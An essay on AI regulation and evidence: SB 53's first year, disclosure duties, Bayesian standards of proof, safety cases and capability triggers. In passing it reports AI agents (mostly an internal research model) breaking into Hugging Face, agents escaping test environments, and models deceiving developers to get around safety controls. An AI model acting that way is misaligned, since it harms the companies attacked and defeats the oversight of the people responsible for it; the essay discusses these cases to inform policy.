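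A regulator could use the same power to collect prices and quantities in the compute market, the evidence most lacking in claims about cost. A US agency generally needs clearance from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more parties, so the FTC often sends nine orders or fewer. Because there are so few firms, nine orders could cover most leading US developers and their cloud providers.

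The main drawbacks are age and secrecy. Some of the contracts in the FTC's study were more than a year old when it was published, in a market where one company's revenue later grew about fourteenfold in a year. The FTC is also not allowed to publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information. It can use the exact figures in its own decisions, but other agencies and independent economists have to work from a summary.

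### When companies volunteer

Governments may need to compel frontier AI companies to disclose evidence, because outsiders usually can't tell whether a silent company has bad news or hasn't looked for any. If they could tell, companies might in theory disclose voluntarily. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that if companies can prove good news at no cost, even a company with mediocre news should disclose it, because customers will assume the worst about any company that stays silent.

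Developers are disclosing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop comes from new questions and new companies in the index, so it may exaggerate the decline in disclosure. The Center for a New American Security (2025) expected voluntary sharing with the US government to prove insufficient as transparency became more costly to companies.

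In September 2026 companies offered two new kinds of voluntary evidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that third-party evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (September 2026). Later that month six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which courts cannot enforce. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026).

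Embedded evaluators could learn things that no written report contains. They could look at tests the company never wrote up, watch how staff respond to alarms and study a model months before release. METR spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach and gave a different account of the agents' motive than the company did, which suggests that a longer stay might reveal much more. But the host decides what the evaluators see, what they may publish and whether to invite them back. A host with something to hide can end the arrangement, so the evidence will tend to stop when it is most needed. A legal right of access would solve that problem, though companies might then be less open in conversation.

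The federal government also gets evidence through a formally voluntary scheme. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 called for developers to give the government access to their models for up to thirty days before release. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) reports that the White House intends to keep the resulting framework secret. She thinks companies comply because resisting government pressure would be worse for them. The arrangement may give officials good evidence about a model, but outsiders cannot check how officials use it. De Mooy suggests publishing the threshold that triggers a review while keeping the tests classified. Export controls on encryption worked that way for decades, with public limits on key length.

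### SB 53 after one year

The visible output of SB 53's first year is a set of public frameworks and model reports. Outsiders can compare these across companies and over time, as *Silent Revision* (2026) did to measure undisclosed changes in developers' safety frameworks. New York and Illinois also adopted versions of the law, and OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit all three states' requirements.

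The confidential part is harder to assess. In early 2026 OES had contact details on its website but had not yet released an official reporting system, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers. SB 53 does not require OES to publish an anonymised summary of incidents until 2027, and there appears to be no official count of the reports OES received in 2026.

The Hugging Face breach was the first serious test of California's SB 53, and the state said it did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed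 to provoke it. Agents that broke into another company and injured no one could fall outside every category. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, thinks the narrower law was a mistake.

That is a serious gap in a duty meant to produce evidence. The breach was among the most informative AI failures of the year, and California learned about it the same way as everybody else. In Carnegie's November 2026 report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step but say that the state needs to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents and to strengthen the organisations that test and assess models. Basic choices were still open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how OES should sort incident reports by urgency.

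Their judgment is well informed but not entirely independent. Singer was a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on which SB 53 is based, and one of his co-authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the report and has since joined Anthropic. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank usually wary of regulation, reaches a similar view of the approach. In its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

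These endorsements concern the law's design more than its results. Other states copied the law, which shows that such duties are politically workable. A decision that officials made differently because of a report would be evidence of the duties' value, but the public record of 2026 contains no clear example.

### What the reports can miss

Companies write the reports, so they have much control over what readers can learn. California's AB 2013, the separate law on training data, is a discouraging example. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examined the first filings. OpenAI's included the statement "We also develop our systems using synthetic data", and Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. Readers cannot learn from either filing what went into a particular model.

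SB 53 has a similar weakness because companies write the standards by which the state will judge them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that it is legally unclear what counts as breaking a framework. A promise to stop training if a model passes a specific test is easier to check than a promise to "take appropriate measures", so a company that makes the specific promise is more easily found in violation. This gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to remove the most informative sentences. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. The group wants a law that requires safety practices to be adequate, which no US state yet has.

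Common formats would help, but somebody has to develop them first. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law includes comparable transparency reports and third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the proposal lists these as obligations without stating what they need in order to work. Two companies' risk assessments are comparable only if both companies tested for the same ability under similar conditions.

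#### Secrecy and staff

Companies can be franker in confidential reports than in public ones, since competitors and hackers don't see them, but outsiders can't catch mistakes in them. SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from California's public records law, and companies may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the attorney general.

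Sharing reports among governments would at least mean that more people read them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as the secure channel. A second agency might notice if a company had described the same event differently to each state.

An agency also needs people who can understand what they receive. If all 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 sent California a summary every quarter, OES would get 48 a year. One specialist could almost keep up by spending a week on each. Checking the summaries is much harder, since the UK's AISI needed five months to build a single hacking test. OES normally deals with wildfires and earthquakes, though at least one contributor to Carnegie's report now works there. In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through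 AI Governance*, Bailey (2026) argues that the federal government is no better prepared, because officials can't reliably measure the dangers of frontier models, haven't settled how to respond to them and lack an agency designed for either job.

#### Models that never leave the company

Some of the most capable models may never reach a customer. OpenAI attributed most of the activity in the Hugging Face breach to an internal research model, and companies increasingly use their own models to automate AI research. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to others, so the public may learn nothing about a model used only internally. The EU's rules mostly apply to models on the market. The AI Act's recitals exclude a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights, and lawyers could dispute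 whether AI research is such a process.

California's confidential summaries cover internal use, and this may be the most valuable evidence that SB 53 produces. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that, as of July 2025, no major developer published risk assessments of models it used only internally. But SB 53 requires companies to summarise their own assessments, so if those are brief, the summaries can be too. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report a model's capabilities, how the company uses it, the safeguards on it and who is in charge. They weigh the benefit of each disclosure against its risks. A list like this would make it harder for companies to omit subjects they would rather not discuss.

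### Do the duties cost more than they are worth?

Trade associations argue that these laws create paperwork without making anyone safer. In Stateline's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025), the Software & Information Industry Association calls the disclosure mandates vague and burdensome. Downey, a policy manager at CCIA, says an independent audit requirement would create "inflexible compliance costs without increasing safety" and warns of rules that differ from state to state. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) wants a single federal law to replace a patchwork he considers costly and confusing.

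Differences between state laws waste some effort. A company that has an incident may face a 72-hour deadline in New York and a 15-day deadline in California, with different definitions of what to report. Still, the regulated companies do not seem to find the combined burden very heavy. OpenAI endorsed SB 315, and its head of global affairs welcomed the three state laws as a move towards a common baseline in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). OpenAI may prefer modest state laws to stricter ones, so its support is better evidence that the burden is light than that the laws work.

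Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* similarly replies that much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already claim to do. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also defends the law as a light way to get the state the data it needs. These replies answer the complaint about cost, but they strengthen the complaint that the law isn't useful, because requiring companies to publish what they were already publishing adds no information. The benefit of SB 53 has to come from what it adds, mainly the internal-use summaries, the incident reports and the penalty for false statements.

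The critics' case is weak if it rests on cost alone. If the units in the value-of-information example are billions of dollars, perfect information is worth $8 billion. Reports that provided only 1% of that value would be worth $80 million, more than six times the highest estimate of what the Commerce Department's 2024 reporting proposal would have cost companies in a year. Audits are more expensive than reports, but they would have to cost a great deal to outweigh the benefits.

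A much more serious objection is that the reports may not be useful, since even an inexpensive reporting duty isn't worth imposing if nobody acts on what firms disclose. Legislators could reduce that risk by deciding in advance what each report is for. For example, California could require OES to send in outside evaluators if two consecutive internal-use summaries describe agents escaping their test environments. Companies would then know which facts matter, and after a few years the state could check whether it had ever acted on the reports.

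## How much proof each kind of rule needs

Company reports can reveal a possible danger without proving that it is real, so lawmakers have to decide how strong the evidence must be before they limit what companies may train, release or buy. They could hardly adopt even a cheap reporting duty if they demanded near-certainty for every rule, but they would ban harmless products if they acted on any plausible suspicion.

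### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In September 2024, days before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, 17 researchers published the best-known call for a demanding standard of proof, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". They thought that major laws written without a clear understanding of the risk could do more harm than good. They also wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.

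Casper and colleagues reply that such a standard favours whatever researchers have found easy or attractive to study. For example, testers can easily spot a chatbot that insults an ethnic group, but subtler prejudice is harder to detect and often survives training against the obvious kind. A review of 100 influential machine learning papers found that they emphasised performance far more than users' rights or ethics. Technology companies also pay for much of the research. The tobacco industry used demands for more proof to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 researchers had company ties that the 2024 statement did not disclose.

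These are good reasons to give little weight to a lack of evidence when nobody has looked hard for any. They don't show that any particular danger exists, and research can also be biased toward finding danger, since some funders mainly support work on catastrophic risks. The undisclosed ties deserve criticism, but they don't make the argument wrong.

The two groups agree on more than this exchange suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also supported transparency requirements, a possible registry of capable models and reports of harm after release. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for rules that produce evidence, including model registration, incident reports and independent risk assessments. They accept that limits on deployment need careful cost-benefit analysis. In a 2025 Stanford HAI interview about a follow-up paper by a larger group, Bommasani described an approach close to what Casper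 and colleagues had asked for, in which policy can speed up the production of evidence so that a lack of it doesn't stop governments from acting.

They still disagree about compute thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues saw no solid evidence for the numbers in current laws and wanted rigorous studies first. Casper and colleagues see no need to wait before requiring registration, because a badly placed threshold would at worst make some companies do unnecessary paperwork. Companies may fear that the information they register will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

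Casper and colleagues have the better argument about registration and reporting, where a mistaken rule would do little harm. The case for a high standard of proof is stronger for a ban or a compute cap. But the 2024 statement doesn't specify how high the standard should be. It also doesn't define "highly committal", so it is unclear whether a thirty-day wait before release would qualify.

### Turning a standard into a number

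Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that the danger is real divided by the chance that it isn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence would appear if the danger were real than if it were not.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 2% chance that a new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the law lets it restrict the model only if the chance is at least 20%. The odds are now 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204 and must reach 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, so the regulator needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.25/0.0204, or about 12.

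A test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones has a likelihood ratio of 8. If 2% of models are dangerous, a flagged model has only a 14% chance of being dangerous, which is much lower than many people expect. Among 1,000 models, 20 would be dangerous. The test would flag 16 of those and 98 harmless ones, so 16 of the 114 flagged models, or 14%, would be dangerous.

A second alarm from an independent test of the same quality would raise the chance that the model is dangerous to 57%. But tests are often not independent, because they may share questions, software or a mistaken idea of what the attacker needs. Suppose a harmless model that triggers the first test has a 50% chance of triggering the second, and a dangerous one has a 90% chance. The second alarm then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8, and the two alarms together raise the chance that the model is dangerous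 to 23%. A regulator should therefore prefer a second test from a different team to another run of the first.

Testers who want to meet the 20% standard with one test should concentrate on reducing false alarms. If they halve the false alarm rate to 5%, an alarm raises the chance that a model is dangerous to 25%. If they instead make the test catch every dangerous model and leave the false alarm rate at 10%, an alarm raises that chance to only 17%.

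The result also depends heavily on the regulator's starting estimate:

| Starting estimate | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 20% | Chance after one alarm | Chance after two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 250 | 0.8% | 6% |
| 2% | 12 | 14% | 57% |
| 10% | 2.25 | 47% | 88% |

Two officials can therefore accept the same test results and reach opposite decisions without either making a mistake. A law can't remove that disagreement, but it can require testers to publish their alarm rates so that each official can apply them to her own estimate. It could also set a minimum likelihood ratio, so that the standard depends on the quality of the evidence rather than on officials' prior beliefs.

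The same calculation shows when a lack of evidence is reassuring. If the test that catches 80% of dangerous models raises no alarm, the chance of danger falls from 2% to about 0.5%. If a test with the same false alarm rate catches just 20% of them and raises no alarm, the chance falls only to 1.8%. Casper and colleagues' complaint about biased research is, in effect, that much of the current lack of evidence is similarly uninformative.

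The alarm rates are the weak point of this approach, because nobody has a large collection of models known to be dangerous on which to measure them. Researchers can train models to have a hidden flaw and count how often a test finds it, but flaws that arise on their own may be harder to find. A regulator should treat a likelihood ratio for a frontier model as a rough estimate and check whether the decision would change if the ratio were half as large.

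### How reversibility changes the standard

The right standard depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *R* be the loss if a regulator adopts a rule against a danger that isn't real, and *W* the loss if it waits when the danger is real. The rule is worth adopting if the chance of danger exceeds

*R* / (*R* + *W*)

This is the break-even probability in another form. In the value-of-information example, a strict rule cost 20 and prevented a loss of 100. A needless rule would waste 20, but if the danger were real, waiting would lose a net 80. The standard is therefore 20/(20 + 80), or 20%.

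Now suppose that the cost and the harm both build up evenly over ten years, so the rule costs 2 a year and a real danger causes a loss of 10 a year. Suppose also that after one year everybody will know whether the danger is real. The standard then depends on which mistakes the regulator can still correct:

| | Regulator can lift a needless rule after a year (*R* = 2) | A needless rule lasts all ten years (*R* = 20) |
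|---|---|---|
| Regulator can stop the harm after a year (*W* = 8) | 20% | 71% |
| Waiting makes the whole loss unavoidable (*W* = 80) | 2.4% | 20% |

If the regulator starts from 2%, it needs a likelihood ratio of about 122 to reach the highest of these standards and only 1.2 to reach the lowest. Reversibility can change the required strength of evidence a hundredfold, but only if one mistake is easier to undo than the other. If the regulator can correct both mistakes or neither, the standard in this example stays at 20%.

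Publishing a dangerous model's weights is close to the bottom row, because the developer can't recall the copies. A closed model is usually closer to the top row, because its developer can switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. This is a reason to accept weaker evidence for delaying a release of weights than for delaying a closed model with the same abilities.

Some rules are harder to undo than they look. A developer may permanently lose customers during a thirty-day delay. A country that cannot buy chips because of export controls may build its own chip industry, which will still exist after the controls end. Lawmakers also tend to leave old rules in place because repealing them takes time and political effort.

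Slow lawmaking makes waiting more harmful. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, warns that legislation could take another 24 months after a dangerous ability appears. In the case where both mistakes can be corrected, waiting would then mean three years of harm instead of one, for a net loss of 24. The standard would fall from 20% to 2/(2 + 24), or about 8%. A legislature could avoid much of that loss by authorising an agency in advance to act once it obtains specified evidence.

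### From reporting duties to chip controls

The ranking below runs roughly from the rules that need the least proof to those that need the most. It synthesizes the evidence discussed so far, and no statute or published standard contains it.

| Rule | Likely cost of a mistake | Evidence suited to it | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Staff time and some risk of leaks | A plausible way for the harm to happen, and a decision that the reports would inform | A general wish to know more |
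| Independent audit | Higher fees and staff time, and false reassurance | Specific duties that an auditor can check, and signs that companies' own accounts are incomplete | A safety framework made up of vague promises |
| Release condition, such as a safeguard or a wait | Lost sales, and users who go without a better model | Repeated tests with known error rates, comparison with models already available, and trials of the safeguard | One benchmark score or one incident |
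| Limit on training | Lost research, and a possible lead for developers outside the rule | Several independent kinds of evidence that lighter rules would fail, and a way to verify compliance | A compute figure or a survey of experts |
| Chip control | Lost exports, and rival suppliers that outlast the control | Estimates of smuggling, domestic production and remote access, and a realistic use for the time gained | A count of the chips blocked |

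The ranking assumes a typical version of each rule, and a short or narrow version needs less proof. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a voluntary example. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained and tested smaller models to get more evidence of how they behaved. A regulator could justify a temporary hold like this with much less evidence than it would need for a permanent cap on training, especially since the hold would help produce the missing evidence.

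A very severe harm can also justify a stricter rule on weaker evidence of risk, but regulators still need good evidence that the rule would work. If smugglers or domestic factories replaced every chip that an export control blocked, the control would achieve nothing, however dangerous the models were.

### Putting the burden on developers

So far the regulator has had to show that a model is dangerous. A legislature can instead make the developer show that the model is safe. Suppose the evidence suggests a 14% chance that the model is dangerous. A regulator who must show at least a 20% chance can't stop the release, but a developer who must show that the chance is below 5% can't go ahead. Whenever the chance is between 5% and 20%, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof.

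US law already puts this burden on the makers of new drugs and aircraft. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a similar approval scheme for AI models above a high compute threshold. A developer would need permission to start training and would apply with a timeline, a forecast of the model's abilities and proof of its security measures. During training, the regulator would list the conditions for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. If the experiments succeeded, the regulator would issue a document stating how the developer may deploy the model.

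*Certified Safe* bases its scheme mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, and points out that only two people had died on US commercial flights since 2010. But the FAA also certified the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed abroad in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing employees had misled the agency about the flight-control software involved. A developer that has the burden of proof has a stronger reason to hide bad results, so the regulator needs a way to check the developer's claims.

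#### Safety cases

Developers can meet the burden with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The operator of a North Sea oil platform, for example, has to explain how a fire could start, what would contain it and why the crew could escape. Britain introduced that duty after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people.

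OpenAI now supports something similar for AI. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says structured safety documentation should be required before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

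OpenAI's practice appears to be narrower. According to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman concerned about artificial intelligence taking control over humans*, Altman wrote that the company prepares safety cases before runs that it expects to increase capability significantly. OpenAI therefore has to predict a run's result to decide whether to prepare a safety case, and a run that unexpectedly produced a dangerous ability might not have one.

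In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before it reaches customers. The company's advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of its parent foundation's board may oversee them. This process does constrain OpenAI, which held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its own standards. But the same organisation argues that a model is safe and judges that argument, which is a much weaker check than having to convince a regulator.

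The loss of a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, in 2006 shows why it matters who judges a safety case. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that those who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. An AI developer that needs a safety case before it can continue an expensive training run would face a similar temptation to assume its system is safe and treat the case as paperwork.

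Courts can supply some of the missing scrutiny. Casper and colleagues note that lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because opponents can use the documents in court. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), internal documents helped show that Ford had known about a dangerous fuel tank. A company with a duty to document risks can't stay silent about them, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives it a reason to deal with the risks it has recorded. A cautious company might still describe them as vaguely as the law allows.

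#### Would approval keep out new companies?

A safety case can cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. If it costs $5 million, it adds 0.5% to a $1 billion training budget but 50% to a $10 million one. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, observe that tests by human experts could be manageable for a large developer but prohibitive for a smaller one. An approval scheme meant to control large developers' models could therefore protect those developers from smaller competitors.

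Some costs are less of a barrier because they grow with use. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors, so a company with fewer users would pay less. A high compute threshold exempts most start-ups, so the barrier would be most serious for a new company that had just raised enough money to cross the threshold. A public testing service could help such companies without lowering the standard.

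Approval also tends to make officials too cautious. They will be blamed if they approve a model that causes a disaster, but if they delay one that would have helped scientists find a treatment, the patients who would have benefited may never find out. A legislature can reduce this bias by setting a deadline for the decision and making the regulator publish what it expects users to lose from a delay.

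#### Can anyone prove that a model is safe?

Another objection is that developers can't prove a general-purpose model safe. A drug has a stated use and a measured dose, but people can use a language model for almost anything. The main challenges *Certified Safe* identifies include the need for a complete list of requirements and a reliable experiment for each. If the law demanded proof that no user could ever cause harm, it would amount to a ban.

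A safety case only has to show that the risk is acceptable in a particular setting, which is much easier in some settings than in others. If a model never leaves an isolated research cluster, its developer can rely mainly on containment, which the developer can test. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research systems. If 3,000 independent attempts all failed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate would be about 0.1%. Users can remove the safeguards from a model with published weights, so its developer would have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

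Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable and what counts as good evidence. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as hoping that international standards will supply "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Until these definitions exist, two developers could submit very different cases for similar models, and a regulator would have little basis for treating them consistently.

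*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that governments first impose broad principles, such as a duty to make models safe and secure, and closely supervise how developers apply them. Governments would then write more specific rules as knowledge improved. This approach suits a regulator that is better at judging a company's practices than at designing them. But Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators have limited expertise, so the plan depends on governments hiring capable staff quickly. Otherwise, developers would in effect decide what the principles mean.

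A legislature can shift the burden of proof as evidence arrives. It could let developers proceed until a test or an incident raises an alarm, and then require them to show that the alarm is false. OpenAI applies a version of this rule to its own monitoring. Staff are expected to pause an activity that may have crossed a critical security boundary unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false positive. This is sensible for a pause because it does little harm and staff can end it at any time. Before imposing a ban lasting months, the regulator should have to show that the alarm comes from a test with a low rate of false positives.

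### Deciding in advance what evidence will change a rule

People who disagree about whether a danger will appear may still agree on what to do if it does. An if-then commitment takes advantage of this by requiring a developer to have certain protections in place if its model has a certain capability. Transformer gives an example from Holden Karnofsky, one of the idea's early advocates. If a model could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, its developer would have to make sure that a determined user couldn't get that advice and that terrorists were very unlikely to obtain the weights. If no model ever had the ability, the rule would cost companies little more than regular testing.

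In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues similarly called for a "blueprint" that matches possible findings about AI to policy responses. Companies had already begun to write such commitments for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the idea to METR's own work in 2023 and counts twelve company policies.

A voluntary trigger holds only as long as the company is willing to keep it. Transformer argued that the law should make companies write commitments and keep them, without dictating the details, because nobody yet knew enough to set the right triggers. SB 53 has since taken roughly that approach, and one result is that a company can lower its legal risk by promising less. By September 2026, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory national safety rules based on capability (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

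On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* recommended a series of capability thresholds that a developer could pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. It would set them mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

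Perplexity in its present form is a poor trigger for a law. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. Requiring more proof at each level is still a good idea, and a regulator could do it with tests that outsiders can run.

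A legal trigger has to be precise enough to settle disputes. The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol was not, because it depended on how METR scored cheating. The law should specify the test, its scoring method, who runs it, how soon the consequence follows and how a developer can appeal. For example, the thirty-day wait could apply only to models that set off alarms on two tests by separate teams. Using the earlier alarm rates and starting estimate, such a model would have up to a 57% chance of being dangerous, compared with 2% for an untested model.

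#### Expiry dates

A trigger sets the evidence needed to bring a rule into force, while an expiry date requires the rule's supporters to produce evidence to keep it. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. Shortly before the ban ended, a study for the Justice Department concluded that the ban's effects on gun violence were likely to be small at best and perhaps too small to measure reliably. Congress let the ban lapse in 2004. If the law had been permanent, Congress would probably have left it in place given the same inconclusive evidence.

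Expiry dates suit rules whose effects appear quickly. A two-year limit on the thirty-day wait would give testers time to record what they found, how often developers fixed it and how long the work took. If they found nothing in the last twenty days of most tests, the legislature could shorten the wait.

They are less suitable for rules against rare disasters, because two years without a disaster would look much the same whether or not the rule worked. The rule's supporters would almost always fail to meet the burden of proof. For such a rule, a legislature could require a public review every two years but keep the rule in force until it votes to end it. In either case, the law should require companies to collect the evidence that the review will need. Otherwise, companies that dislike the rule would benefit from keeping poor records.

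#### Automatability triggers

O'Keefe and Frazier, who generally take opposite sides on how strictly to regulate AI, propose an "automatability trigger", under which a rule would take effect only once AI could do most of the compliance work cheaply. They expect AI to take over much of that work, such as testing models, watching for incidents and filing reports.

O'Keefe and Frazier's example is a law against the unauthorised export of the weights of a model that makes it much easier for a novice to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the Commerce Secretary found that an automated test could identify such models. The test would have to be available to every company for at most $10,000 per model, wrongly clear at most 1% of dangerous models, and wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless ones. They give these figures only as illustrations.

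A test that good would have a likelihood ratio of 99. Even so, if 2% of the models tested were dangerous, about a third of its alarms would be false. The law should therefore let a developer ask for a second test by human experts. Regulators would also have to keep the test away from people who might use its scores to train a more dangerous model, a risk that O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge.

The approach works best for paperwork and testing. It can't shorten a thirty-day wait, and AI can't physically guard a data centre. But the approach would help small companies more directly than a compute threshold does, because it limits what each company has to pay. It would also give developers a reason to build compliance tools, since they would know there would be a market for them.

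Its main weakness is that the trigger depends on the cost of compliance, not on how dangerous models have become. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen might arrive years before a $10,000 test for that ability, and the law would not apply until the test existed. O'Keefe and Frazier concede that their triggers could bring rules in too late. A legislature could reduce that risk by having the law also take effect as soon as an independent test found the ability in any model, even if compliance was still expensive.
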